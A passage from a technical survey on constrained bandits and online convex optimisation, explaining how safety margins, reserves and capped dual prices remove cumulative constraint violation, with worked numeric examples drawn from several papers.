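The other experiment used the four-armed problem from the previous section, with noisy rewards and costs that were always 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues compared their pessimistic-optimistic algorithm with OPA, which Pacchiano and colleagues designed for constraints on the expected cost of each round's policy. Both satisfied the constraint, and the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm had much lower regret. But no arm exceeds the allowance on average, so every policy satisfies the constraint in expectation, and there was no systematic overshoot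 for the margin to cancel.

### Expected totals and single runs

The theorem limits the expected total, which is an average over all possible runs. Suppose half of all runs end 50 over the budget and the other half end 70 under it. The expected total is −10, so the violation as the theorem defines it is zero, even though half of the runs break the budget.

In a corollary, Liu and colleagues bound the chance that a single run exceeds its budget. This can happen only if Q is higher than the sum of the margins, and the exponential tail in Hajek's lemma implies that such values of Q become very rare as the run goes on. After a sufficiently large round τ, the chance that a run with one constraint is over budget is at most of order e^(−δ√τ/50).

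In the corollary, the starting round is of order 1/δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, but the explicit expression in its proof grows like 1/δ⁴ when the slack is small. With a slack of 1, that expression gives about one million rounds, compared with 38,000 for the expected total. By then, the chance of being over budget is at most about two in a billion. This bound applies to each round separately, so it does not directly give the chance that a run stays within budget at every round from then on.

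### When the learner sees costs only afterwards

Many learners find out the cost of an action only after taking it. Liu and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case by assuming that the expected cost, like the reward, is a weighted sum of d features. The learner then estimates the cost of each action from past observations and uses the lowest plausible value in both the score and the update of Q.

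When the learner underestimates costs, Q understates the overspending, as it does without tightening, so the margin must cover this gap as well. Liu and colleagues set the margin to 4d log(1 + T)/√t, which adds up to about 8d√τ log(1 + T) over the first τ rounds. In the proof, up to 5d√τ log(1 + T) covers the underestimated costs and about d√τ log(1 + T) covers the growth of Q. The remaining 2d√τ log(1 + T) eventually brings the expected total below zero.

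The waiting time is now of order d² log²(T)/δ⁴. It depends on T because a longer run needs wider confidence regions. With two features, a slack of 1 and a run of 10 million rounds, the formula guarantees zero violation after about 4.3 million rounds. With the same features and slack, a run of one million rounds would end before the guarantee took effect.

Zhou and Ji warn that the drift argument can have a gap when the learner estimates costs. Hajek's lemma requires Q to fall on average given that it currently has some particular high value. A confidence region guarantees only that the cost estimates are below the true costs in all but a small fraction of runs. Q and the estimates depend on the same past observations, so the estimates may exceed the true costs much more often in runs where Q is high. For example, a streak of unusually high observed costs for arm B can push its estimate above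 its true cost and make the learner avoid it. If the learner plays A instead, the same streak also causes Q to rise.

The proof of the linear-cost extension multiplies the current value of Q by 1/T, the overall probability that an estimate is too high, as if that probability were the same for every value of Q. The main theorem does not have this problem, because there the learner sees new costs in each round that are independent of Q.

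Zhou and Ji describe a repair that starts by considering only the runs in which all the estimates are optimistic in every round. In those runs, Q falls whenever it is high, whatever happened earlier, which gives a bound on the violation that holds with high probability instead of on average. A bound on the expected total violation should follow with little extra work. If the estimates fail in at most a fraction 1/T of runs, and the violation in any run is at most T, the failures add at most 1 to the expectation.

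### A proof that caps the price

Zhou and Ji's proof for their own algorithm is different and needs no drift lemma. In their setting, the learner sees rewards and costs only after acting, and neither has to be linear. They assume that both are smooth functions of the action, with smoothness defined by a kernel, which measures how similar two actions are. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, then estimates the reward and cost of every action, including untried ones, and gives an uncertainty for each estimate.

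Their learner tracks the price λ_t directly, where λ_t corresponds to Q_t/V. After each round, the price changes by the estimated signed cost divided by V, but it stays between zero and a cap C. Rewards lie between −B and B, so the shadow price is at most 2B/δ, and they set C to at least twice that, 4B/δ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a slack δ of 0.2, the cap would be at least 20.

Because of the cap, the earlier argument about adding up the updates no longer works. When the price is at the cap, further overspending leaves no trace in it, so the final price does not limit the total signed cost. The proof compares the learner's changing price with a fixed price λ instead. For any λ between 0 and C,

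$$\text{regret}+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(x_t)\;\le\;E(\lambda)+\frac{V\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{TG^2}{2V}.$$

Here E(λ) is the accumulated estimation error, with errors in the cost weighted by λ, and G is the largest possible size of a signed cost. The last two terms come from tracking the squared distance between the price λ_t and λ over the run. Each update moves the price by at most G/V, and cutting the price off at 0 or C never moves it further from λ.

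Setting λ = 0 gives the regret bound. For the violation, set λ = C and V = G√T/C, so that the last two terms add up to CG√T. If the learner has overspent, then

$$\text{regret}+C\times\text{violation}\;\le\;E(C)+CG\sqrt T .$$

Bounding the violation with this inequality also requires a lower bound on regret, which can be negative because a learner that overspends can earn more than the benchmark. The previous section showed that this extra reward is at most λ* per unit of overspending, so regret is at least −λ* times the violation. Therefore, (C − λ*) times the violation is at most the right-hand side of the inequality. Since C is at least 2λ*, the violation is at most 2E(C)/C + 2G√T. The cap C must exceed the shadow price λ*, or the extra reward from overspending could outweigh the highest penalty in the comparison.

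The learner adds a margin ε to the estimated signed cost in every price update. The same proof, applied to the tightened problem, bounds the sum of the tightened costs by b√T for some b, and the true total is lower by εT. A margin of b/√T is therefore enough to bring the bound on the true total to zero at the end of the run. Since the margin may not exceed δ/2, this works only if T is at least 4b²/δ². A margin of that size can leave only half the slack, which doubles the bound on the shadow price, so by the reasoning above the cap should be 8B/δ. V remains proportional to δ√T, as in the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm, and regret again grows like √T/δ, apart from the estimation error.

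Zhou and Ji's result holds, with a probability the designer chooses, for the actions the learner takes in a single run, although it counts their mean costs and ignores the noise. It applies only at round T, because V and the margin are fixed in advance for a run of that length. The drift proof covers every round after the waiting time and works with a margin that changes from round to round.

Capping the dual variable also allows other exploration methods. The drift proof needs estimates that are optimistic in every round. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random function that is plausible given the data and acts as if it were true, so its estimates are optimistic only some of the time. Zhou and Ji show that this is enough for their proof if the estimates are optimistic with at least some fixed probability in each round and rarely far from the truth. Their result for Thompson sampling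 covers only problems in which the best policy is a single action, which excludes arms A and B. They avoid this restriction with a variant that draws one random number for the reward estimates and one for the constraint estimates in each round, and applies each number to all actions.

The cumulative violation was zero for every algorithm in Zhou and Ji's simulations, so they also counted the rounds that broke the constraint. On artificial data with 100 possible actions, their algorithms broke it in at most 5 of 10,000 rounds. They also searched for the highest average reading among 41 light sensors and for the most profitable of 29 stocks. In both tests the signed cost is a threshold minus the reward, and for the sensors the threshold is half the highest reward. The sensor with the highest reading therefore easily satisfies the constraint, and a learner that ignored the constraint would end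 up at the same sensor. Like the four-armed test, the sensor test does not show how well a margin works when the constraint and the reward conflict.

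## How large the margin should be and how it should change over time

Zhou and Ji's margin of b/√T follows a rule that works for many other learners. Suppose a learner's total signed cost exceeds the limit it works with by at most U(T) after T rounds. With a fixed margin ε, this guarantee applies to the tightened constraint:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t+\varepsilon)\le U(T),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\le U(T)-\varepsilon T .$$

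A margin of ε = U(T)/T makes the last expression zero. By the mixture argument, it adds at most εT/δ = U(T)/δ to the regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A learner with a better violation bound therefore pays less to remove its violation. For a slack of 0.2, the rule gives:

| U(T) | Margin, T = 10,000 | Added regret, at most | Margin, T = 1,000,000 | Added regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
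| T^(3/4) | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.032 | 158,000 |
| √T | 0.01 | 500 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.00001 | 50 |

If the learner's regret grows like √T without tightening, then with tightening it grows like T^(3/4) in the first row and still like √T in the second and third.

The margin must also stay below the slack δ, which sets a minimum length for the run. With U(T) = c√T, T must exceed (c/δ)², and with U(T) = cT^(3/4), it must exceed (c/δ)⁴. For c = 4 and δ = 0.2, these minimums are 400 and 160,000 rounds.

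### When the bound depends on the margin

The rule assumes that the margin does not change U(T). However, many violation bounds grow as the slack shrinks, and a margin of ε reduces the slack from δ to δ − ε. For example, a bound of √T divided by the slack, the form that Yu and colleagues set out to improve, rises from √T/δ to √T/(δ − ε).

With δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, the bound without a margin is 500, which suggests a margin of 0.05. But the remaining slack is then 0.15 and the bound rises to 667, while the margins add up to only 500. The designer needs a margin for which

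$$\varepsilon\,(\delta-\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left-hand side is largest at ε = δ/2, where it equals δ²/4, so no margin works unless T is at least 16/δ⁴. Here that minimum is 10,000 rounds, and at 10,000 rounds the only margin that works is 0.1. With a million rounds, a margin of 0.0051 is enough, close to the simple rule's 0.005.

### A margin of order T^(−1/4)

The rule appeared early in online convex optimisation. In each round the learner chooses a point from a convex set and then sees a convex loss function, which may change arbitrarily from round to round. For example, a grid operator sets the output of several power plants each hour before knowing the demand. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed point that satisfies the constraints. The mixture argument does not require a coin flip here, because the learner can choose the weighted average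 of two points.

In the basic version, the constraint functions are fixed and the learner knows them, so it could satisfy them in every round. Gradient descent does this by moving to the nearest allowed point after each step, and its regret grows like √T. But finding that point can take a lot of computation. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, avoided this step by requiring the constraints to hold only in total over all rounds.

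Their learner takes a gradient step on the loss plus λ times the signed cost, and moves back only if it has left a large ball that contains the allowed set. It then raises or lowers λ according to the signed cost, with an extra term that pulls λ towards zero. For one constraint, the proof leads to

$$\text{regret}+\frac{(\text{violation})^2}{C\sqrt T}\ \le\ a\sqrt T ,$$

where a and C do not depend on T. Dropping the violation term gives a √T bound on regret. If regret were never negative, the violation would also be at most of order √T. But regret can be as low as −FT, where F is the largest possible difference in loss between two points in one round. Substituting −FT for the regret gives a violation bound of order T^(3/4).

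The previous section used the shadow price to bound how negative the regret can be. That argument fails when losses change arbitrarily, because a learner that adapts to the changing losses can do far better than any fixed decision without violating the constraints. If the loss function were the same in every round, the argument would hold and the inequality above would give a violation of order √T.

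To remove the violation, Mahdavi and colleagues replace the signed cost g(x) with g(x) + ε and set ε = bT^(−1/4). The bound on the total signed cost becomes bT^(3/4) − εT, which is zero. The regret bound rises to

$$a\sqrt T+\frac{G}{\sigma}\,b\,T^{3/4}.$$

G is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with distance, and σ is a lower limit on the steepness of the constraint function at the tightened boundary. A margin of ε moves that boundary by roughly ε/σ at most, so it raises the loss by at most Gε/σ per round. Slack guarantees some steepness, because a convex constraint function that falls from −ε at the tightened boundary to −δ at a point within distance R has a slope of at least (δ − ε)/R at that boundary. To set the margin, the designer needs to know T and upper limits on the losses, the gradients and the size of the set, but not σ.

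Better untightened bounds soon made smaller margins possible. Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau obtained a family of bounds with an adjustable exponent β, as Yu and Neely (2016) recount in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*. Regret grows like T to the power of the larger of β and 1 − β, and violation grows like T^(1−β/2). Without tightening, β = 1/2 gives the lowest regret. When the regret added by the margin is included, the best choice is β = 2/3, where regret and violation both grow like T^(2/3). The rule would then give zero violation with regret of order T^(2/3), an improvement on T^(3/4).

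### Constant violation without a margin

Without a margin, Yu and Neely's algorithm keeps regret at order √T and bounds the violation by a constant for the same problem with fixed, known constraints.

Like the primal-dual learner, it keeps a tally Q, but its reward weight V is 1/√T instead of about √T. One unit of overspending therefore raises the price by √T, so the price can be high while Q stays small. The learner evaluates a known function, so its tally contains no noise. With noisy costs, such a small V would make the price fluctuate sharply.

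A small V still causes two difficulties. A high price could make the learner jump from one extreme point to another, so each step includes a penalty of order √T times the squared distance moved. The other difficulty is in the regret bound. The usual proof adds the squared signed cost divided by V in every round, which would total T^1.5 for this V. To avoid that, the algorithm uses the price

$$\sqrt T\,\big(Q_{t+1}+g(x_t)\big).$$

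Q_{t+1} already includes the latest signed constraint value g(x_t), so the weight on the constraint counts it twice. The second copy serves as a forecast of g(x_{t+1}), which is accurate because the constraint function stays the same and the movement penalty keeps x_{t+1} close to x_t. In the proof, the squared constraint values from neighbouring rounds then cancel, except for a term that the movement penalty offsets.

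Slack enters only in the bound on Q. Moving to a strictly feasible point costs at most the movement penalty, of order √T, plus smaller terms, and reduces the penalised cost by about √T·Qδ. Once Q exceeds a constant divided by δ, the reduction is worth more than the move, and Q falls. The total violation of each constraint is then at most

$$2G_c+\frac{\tfrac12(L^2+1)R^2+2G_c^2+2DR}{\delta}.$$

R is the largest distance between two points in the set, D limits the gradients of the losses, G_c limits the size of the signed costs, and L limits how fast those costs change. If all four equal 1 and the slack is 0.2, the violation is at most 27 however long the run lasts, and the regret bound is 3.5√T, or 350 after 10,000 rounds. The designer must supply L and T but not the slack.

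An explicit margin is needed only to reduce this constant to zero. In the same example, a margin of 28/T is enough for any run of at least 10,000 rounds, even after allowing for the slack it uses up. It adds at most 28/0.2 = 140 to the regret, however long the run is. Choosing the margin requires a lower bound on the slack and values for R, D and G_c.

If the number of rounds T is unknown, Yu and Neely restart the algorithm in periods that double in length, starting with 2 rounds. Each period can add a constant amount of violation, so the total grows like log T, while regret stays of order √T. A designer could also tighten the constraint in each period by a margin equal to that constant divided by the period's length. Once the periods are long enough for the margin to fit within the slack, each one would end without adding to the total violation.

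Yu and Neely tested their algorithm over 5,000 rounds on a problem with three random linear constraints, where each decision is a point in a square. It had the smallest violation of the algorithms they compared. But one corner of the square always satisfies all three constraints, with an average slack of 2 in each, so the test is weak evidence of how the algorithm performs when there is little slack.

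The constant bound depends on the constraint function staying fixed. If a new function arrives every round, the last signed cost may predict the next one poorly, even if the learner hardly moves. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) lists a violation bound of order √T/δ for an earlier algorithm by Neely and Yu for changing constraints. With fixed constraints, even the slack may be unnecessary. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) credits a 2022 algorithm with achieving √T regret and constant violation without needing a strictly feasible point.

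### Fixed and decaying margins

For a learner whose violation grows like √T, the designer can use a fixed margin of order 1/√T or a margin of order 1/√t that decays from round to round. Suppose the violation bound is 4√τ at every round τ. Over 10,000 rounds, the fixed margin that cancels it is 4/√T = 0.04. A decaying margin should add up to about 4√τ by every round τ. The increase in 4√τ from one round to the next is about 2/√τ, so ε_t = 2/√t is the natural choice. The bounds on the total signed cost are then:

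| Round τ | No margin | Fixed margin, 0.04 | Decaying margin, 2/√t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 80 | 64 | 2.9 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0 | 2.9 |

With the fixed margin, the learner may be over budget until the last round, as in the noiseless run in the previous section. Doubling this margin would bring the violation bound to zero from round 2,500 but would also double the bound on the lost reward. The decaying margin leaves a small constant in the violation bound because the sum of 2/√t is slightly below 4√τ. Raising its coefficient from 2 to 2.1 brings the bound to zero from about round 225.

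The decaying margin also doesn't depend on the length of the run, T. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues still takes T as an input, but only because its confidence region for the rewards contains log T. A fixed margin suits a budget checked once, on a date known in advance. The decaying margin is better for a limit that must hold at every later time, or for a run of unknown length.

A margin that shrinks over time can be too large at the start. With a slack of 0.2, a margin of 2/√t exceeds the slack for the first 99 rounds, so no policy can satisfy the tightened constraint in those rounds. The margins add up to 37 over that period, while playing arm B every time offsets only 19.8, so Q must rise by at least 17. The usual proofs do not cover these rounds, and the last column of the table assumes that the 4√τ bound still holds there.

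With noiseless arms A and B, a margin of 2/√t and the reward weight of Liu and colleagues (0.163√t for this slack), the learner plays A once and then B until about round 343. Q peaks at about 18 in round 100 and then falls, and by the time the learner returns to A it has underspent by about 68. Its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 381, compared with about 384 for a fixed margin of 0.04 and the same reward weight. The infeasible rounds make almost no difference to regret, because with these two arms regret equals total underspending, which is the sum of the margins minus the final value of Q.

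The general bound is much more pessimistic. With this margin, the term that Liu and colleagues add for infeasible rounds is about 1,700, although the learner can lose at most 99 in those rounds. The rest of the term allows for reward lost later, while Q comes back down.

A designer who knows the slack can avoid the infeasible phase by capping the margin at half the slack. With a coefficient of 2, the cap of 0.1 applies for the first 400 rounds and removes about 37 from the sum of the margins, so the remaining bound rises from about 3 to 40. A coefficient of 2.5 offsets this, but the bound doesn't reach zero until around round 3,900.

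A decaying margin can reduce the reward more than a fixed margin with the same total. Each further unit of margin reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before, so a given total loses the least reward when every round has the same margin, provided that margin is feasible. In the four-armed test of Liu and colleagues, a margin of up to 0.3 does not reduce the reward. A fixed margin of 0.04 therefore loses no reward, while a margin of 2/√t exceeds 0.3 for the first 44 rounds and reduces the reward by about 16 in total. With arms A and B, the loss is proportional to the margin, so the margin's timing hardly matters.

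### Trading regret for violation without slack

Sinha and Vaze reduce violation with an algorithm that needs no slack. In their setting, losses and constraints can both change arbitrarily, and the learner sees them only after acting. They measure strong violation, so a margin could not offset earlier violations. The algorithm requires only that some single point satisfy the constraint in every round, and regret compares the learner with the best such point. This restriction on the benchmark avoids the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues.

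The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. With a decision set of d dimensions, and ignoring logarithms,

$$\text{regret}\ \text{is of order}\ \sqrt{dT}+T^{\beta},\qquad \text{violation}\ \text{is of order}\ d\,T^{1-\beta}.$$

For a fixed d, β = 1/2 gives regret and violation bounds that both grow like √T. At β = 2/3, the regret bound grows like T^(2/3) and the violation bound like T^(1/3). When β is above 1/2, halving the violation bound doubles the regret bound. At β = 1, the regret bound grows like T, so that choice is useful only when there are constraints but no losses.

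The simplest case has N actions, at least one of which never violates the constraint. The learner chooses probabilities for the actions, sees every action's loss and violation, and tracks the total Q of its expected violations. It then runs Hedge, a standard method that favours actions with low past losses, on each action's loss plus a weight times its violation. The weight is the derivative of e^(λQ), where λ = T^(β−1)/(20 ln N), so it grows exponentially with Q.

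The proof relies on a type of regret bound that is small when the comparison action has a small total loss. The action that never violates pays no penalty, however large the weight becomes, so its total loss stays below T. For a suitable λ, this gives

$$\text{regret}+c\,e^{\lambda Q}\ \le\ \text{a term of order }\sqrt{T\ln N}+T^{\beta}+\ln N$$

for some constant c > 0. Dropping the exponential gives the regret bound. Regret cannot be below −T, so e^(λQ) is at most of order T, and Q is at most of order (ln T)/λ, which is T^(1−β) ln N ln T. The constants matter in practice. With two actions, a million rounds and β = 2/3, T^(1−β) is 100, but (ln T)/λ is about 19,000.

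Sinha and Vaze handle general convex sets by approximating the set with a finite collection of points and treating each point as an action. For smooth functions, they give a method based on gradient descent that needs less computation and has the same dependence on β.

Their theorem describes what a learner can achieve and does not rule out doing better. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) reports violation that grows more slowly than √T, with no increase in the growth rate of regret.

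## Keeping a reserve when an exhausted budget ends the run

In the problems so far, a learner that exceeded its budget kept playing, and the excess counted as a violation. In other problems the learner has to stop, as a shop must stop selling when its stock runs out. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) modelled such problems in *Bandits with Knapsacks*. The learner has m actions, T rounds and a budget B for each of d resources. Each action yields a random reward and uses a random amount of each resource, all between 0 and 1. The run ends as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. In their pricing example, B is the number of items in stock and T is the number of customers. An action is a price, the reward is the revenue from a sale, and each sale uses one item. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) lists search and display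 advertising among the later applications.

The learner can now overspend by at most one unit, in the final round. If it spends too quickly, it loses rounds at the end of the run instead.

Let T be 10,000 and B be 2,000, so the allowance is 0.2 per round. Take the two arms from the earlier examples, the high-cost arm (reward 0.8, cost 0.7) and the low-cost arm (reward 0.3, cost 0.2), and ignore noise. The best policy plays the low-cost arm in every round, spends exactly 2,000 and earns 3,000. Suppose a learner plays the high-cost arm for 190 rounds before it identifies this policy. It has spent 133, 95 more than the allowance for those rounds. The remaining 1,867 covers 9,335 plays of the low-cost arm, so the run ends 475 rounds early with a total reward of about 2,953.

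A learner with a reserve of 100 plans as if its budget were 1,900. After the same 190 rounds, it plays the arm that uses less budget in 95% of rounds and does nothing in the other 5%. It reaches round 10,000 having spent about 1,997 and earned about 2,948. The two learners earn nearly the same because both spend nearly the whole budget. The reserve spreads the idle rounds over the run instead of leaving them all to the end. Without the early mistake, the reserve would have gone unspent, and the learner would have earned 150 less than the best reward, a loss of 5%.

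### Slack from doing nothing

In this model, the learner can choose to do nothing. Badanidiyuru and colleagues call this action the null arm, and other papers call it a no-op or void action. It earns no reward and uses no resources, so its slack is the full per-round allowance, B/T, for every resource. The learner is given B and T, so it can compute this slack before the first round.

The learner can free a share ε of the budget by taking the void action with probability ε in each round and following the best policy otherwise. Expected spending and expected reward both fall by that share. This is the mixture argument, with the void action as the strictly feasible policy that earns zero. In the example, the margin is 100/10,000 = 0.01 per round and the slack is 0.2, so ε = 0.01/0.2 = 5%, as before.

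The learner can lose less reward if it has a better way to save budget than doing nothing. With a budget of 4,000, as in the earlier examples, a 5% reserve is a margin of 0.02 per round. The learner meets it by replacing some plays that use a lot of budget with plays that use little, and loses only 4% of the reward.

### Losing rounds or setting aside a share

In the 2017 revision of their paper, Badanidiyuru and colleagues give two algorithms, and neither keeps a reserve. One puts a weight on each resource and raises it exponentially as the resource is used. It then plays the action with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to estimated weighted resource use. The other keeps every mix of actions that could still be optimal given the data, and explores each action as much as those mixes allow. Both run until the time or a budget runs out, and the proofs count any unplayed rounds as lost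 reward.

The proof for the second algorithm bounds how far average spending can exceed B/T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total overshoot is of order √(dmB), so the run loses a fraction of its rounds, of order √(dm/B). The overshoot grows with √B rather than √T because spending in each round lies between 0 and 1 and averages B/T, so its variance is at most B/T. Over T rounds, the noise adds up to about √B, which is 45 in the example, compared with 100 for √T.

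Write OPT for the expected total reward of the best policy that knows all the distributions and can adapt to the remaining budget. The price-based algorithm has a regret of order

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}}+\mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{\frac{m}{B}}$$

apart from logarithms. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Their hard example has arms that all earn 1, with one arm using slightly less of the resource than the others. Finding that arm uses up budget whether or not the learner keeps a reserve.

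The reserve came a year later, when Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, replaced B with (1 − ε)B. In each round, their learner uses optimistic estimates to solve a linear program for the mix with the highest reward whose cost is at most (1 − ε)B/T per round, and draws an action from that mix. The reserved share is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma m}{B}}+\frac{\gamma m\log T}{B},\qquad \gamma=\log\frac{mTd}{p},$$

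where p is the failure probability. They choose ε so that, with high probability, actual spending exceeds the sum of the optimistic cost estimates by at most εB. The linear program keeps that sum at or below (1 − ε)B, so

$$\text{total spending}\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon B\;=\;B,$$

and the run lasts until round T. By the scaling argument, the smaller budget lowers the best attainable reward by at most ε·OPT. This has the same order as the second term of the regret bound above, so the reserve does not worsen the growth rate.

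Applied literally, the formula gives a large reserve for a short run. With two arms, one resource, a failure probability of 1% and the budget of 2,000, ε is about 0.25 and the reserve is about 508. If the budget and the number of rounds are both 100 times larger, ε falls to about 0.016.

The same method works for constraints other than budgets. Agrawal and Devanur allow any convex set as the target for the average outcome. The learner aims for a smaller set inside it, chosen so that every point within ε of the smaller set lies in the original.

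### Budgets near √T

Small budgets are harder to handle when each round brings a new context. In *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2015) assume that expected rewards and costs are linear in m features, and their theorem requires B > mT^(3/4). With two features and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 2,000, so the budget in the example narrowly fails this condition. They leave open whether similar bounds hold for budgets as small as m√T, which is 200 here.

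Their algorithm needs a number Z that converts resource use into reward, and estimates it in a preliminary phase. Z must be between OPT/B and a constant multiple of (OPT/B + 1). *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) avoids Z and somewhat relaxes the requirement on B, but only for a finite set of contexts.

*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) explains where T^(3/4) comes from. A primal-dual learner that changes its price in steps of order 1/√T has an overshoot of order λ*√T, where λ* is the shadow price. Since λ* can be as high as T/B, the reserve may have to be of order T^(3/2)/B, which is less than the budget B only if B exceeds T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, a budget of 2,000 over 10,000 rounds needs a reserve of 500, while a budget of 1,000 needs a reserve of 1,000,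 which leaves nothing to spend.

The interest in small budgets comes from a fairness problem, in which a public programme is meant to spend the same amount per person in each group, within a tolerance. Even a fair random allocation produces differences in total spending of order √T, so a strict tolerance corresponds to a budget not much larger than √T. Costs in this problem can be negative, and there may be no void action.

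Their algorithm is the primal-dual learner with a margin, and the step size of its price updates corresponds to 1/V. The best step size is of order λ*/√T, because the price then reaches λ* quickly enough to keep the overshoot at order √T. Since λ* is unknown, Chzhen and colleagues search for the step size during the run:

1. The learner starts with a step size of 1/√T.
2. It runs until its spending since the last restart exceeds the tightened allowance by a threshold of order √T, apart from logarithms.
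3. It then restarts with twice the step size.

Once the step size is large enough, which takes at most about log₂ T restarts, the learner stops reaching the threshold with high probability. The total overshoot is therefore at most the number of phases times the threshold, and Chzhen and colleagues set the reserve slightly above this product. The reserve depends only on T, the failure probability and the number of constraints, and grows like √T up to logarithmic factors.

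With high probability, total costs stay within the budget at round T, and regret is of order (1 + λ*)√T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires the budget to be at least twice the reserve and some policy to satisfy the constraints with the budget reduced by that amount. A void action guarantees the second condition. It also limits the shadow price when every other action costs at least some fixed α. The learner can then use those other actions in at most a fraction B/(αT) of rounds, so the budget adds at most B/(αT) to the reward per round. The resulting bound on λ* is at most 2/α, however small the budget is.

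Chzhen and colleagues warn that their constants are much larger than necessary. For 10,000 rounds, one constraint and a failure probability of 1%, their formula gives a reserve of more than 330,000, although no budget can exceed 10,000. Even with the largest possible allowance of 1 per round, the reserve is small enough for the theorem to apply only after roughly 300 million rounds. The result establishes how small a budget can be relative to the number of rounds in very long runs, but a designer could not use the formula to set a reserve for a run of ordinary length.

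They also sketch an argument that some reserve is necessary. Random fluctuations in total cost are of order √T, so a learner that aims exactly at the budget will sometimes exceed it. To avoid this, the learner needs a margin of order 1/√T per round, which reduces its reward by about λ*√T. They do not give a full proof, and the argument does not apply when there is a void action, because the learner can then stop spending when the budget runs low.

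### Continuing after the budget is spent

*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints*, by Slivkins, Sankararaman, Zhou and Foster, removes the hard stop, so the learner plays all T rounds and any excess again counts as a violation. A packing constraint caps a total at B, and a covering constraint requires a total of at least B. The amounts used can be negative, as when a shop restocks.

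The method runs two learning algorithms against each other. One spreads a weight of 1 over the constraints, and the other picks an action after seeing the weights. With only packing constraints, the action's payoff in a round is

$$\text{reward}+\eta\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(1-\frac{T}{B}\,c_i\Big),$$

where λ_i is the weight on constraint i, c_i is the amount the action uses, and η sets the size of the penalty. For a covering constraint, the sign of the bracket changes. The algorithm that picks actions maximises this payoff and the one that sets the weights minimises it, so the weights move towards the constraints that the learner is breaking.

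With a hard stop and a void action, η = 1 is enough. Without the hard stop, the penalty must outweigh the reward gained by overspending, as in Zhou and Ji's proof. Slivkins and colleagues write ζ for the slack as a share of the allowance, so δ = ζB/T. They set η to 2/ζ, twice the largest possible shadow price in these units.

Let R be the two algorithms' combined regret, relative to the size of the payoffs and with an allowance for noise. R is typically of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the learner's regret and its largest violation are both at most a constant times R/δ. The designer needs to know ζ but not a policy that attains it.

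An appendix to the paper adds a reserve to remove the violation. The algorithm gets a budget of (1 − ε)B, with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{16\,TR}{\zeta B^2},\qquad\text{so the reserve is}\qquad \varepsilon B=\frac{16R}{\delta}.$$

A packing constraint needs no other change. For a covering constraint, a lower target would loosen the requirement, so the learner also subtracts 2εB/T from the recorded output in every round. It must then produce (1 + ε)B to reach a recorded total of (1 − ε)B, so both kinds of constraint are stricter by εB.

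The proof requires ε to be at most ζ/2, so that at least half the slack remains. With η = 4/ζ, the earlier guarantee limits the violation of the stricter constraints to 16R/δ, which equals the reserve, so the original constraints hold. The theorem as printed gives this result only for the constraint with the smallest violation, but the proof covers all of them.

By the mixture argument, the reserve adds at most 16R/δ² to the regret. This bound grows like 1/δ², whereas the terms due to tightening in Liu and colleagues' bound grow like 1/δ. The extra factor arises because the violation that the reserve must cover is proportional to 1/δ here, and each unit of reserve can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to 1/δ.

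The limit on ε also brings back the T^(3/4) requirement. Suppose R is exactly √T and there is a void action, so that ζ is close to 1. The budget must then be at least about 5.7T^(3/4), or 5,700 for 10,000 rounds. With an allowance of 0.2 per round, the guarantee holds only from about 640,000 rounds, where the reserve is half the budget.

### Minimum totals

A void action provides no slack for a covering constraint. If the learner must produce at least 0.1 sales per round on average, doing nothing leaves it 0.1 short in every round, so slack has to come from actions that produce more than the minimum. A hard stop also makes no sense for a covering constraint, because the running total starts at zero and normally stays below the required total for most of the run.

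If there is also a spending limit, the same policy must satisfy both constraints strictly. Suppose an advertiser can spend at most 0.2 per round and needs at least 0.1 sales per round, and its only advertisement costs 0.4 and brings in 0.3 sales on average. Showing it in a share q of rounds leaves a slack of 0.2 − 0.4q in spending and 0.3q − 0.1 in sales. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 3/7, where both are about 0.029. With the spending limit alone, the void action would give a slack of 0.2, which is seven times as large. A regret bound that grows like 1/δ², where δ is the slack, is therefore 49 times larger with the sales requirement. The advertiser cannot calculate this slack from the budget and the number of rounds, because it depends on the advertisement's average cost and sales, which it has yet to estimate.

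## Multi-step decisions: from zero total violation to safety in every episode

Unlike in the problems so far, an action in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) affects the learner's next state as well as the current reward and cost. Each episode has H steps. At each step, the learner is in one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and moves at random to a new state. A policy π sets the probability of each action for every state and step. Its signed cost g(π) is the expected total cost of an episode minus the allowance per episode.

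The transition probabilities are unknown, so a policy's expected cost can be uncertain even when the cost of every action is known. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut that sometimes leads into a crowded corridor. The shortcut has cost 0 and crossing the crowded corridor has cost 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of meeting a crowd. If that probability is 0.2, an estimate based on 100 trips is typically off by 0.04.

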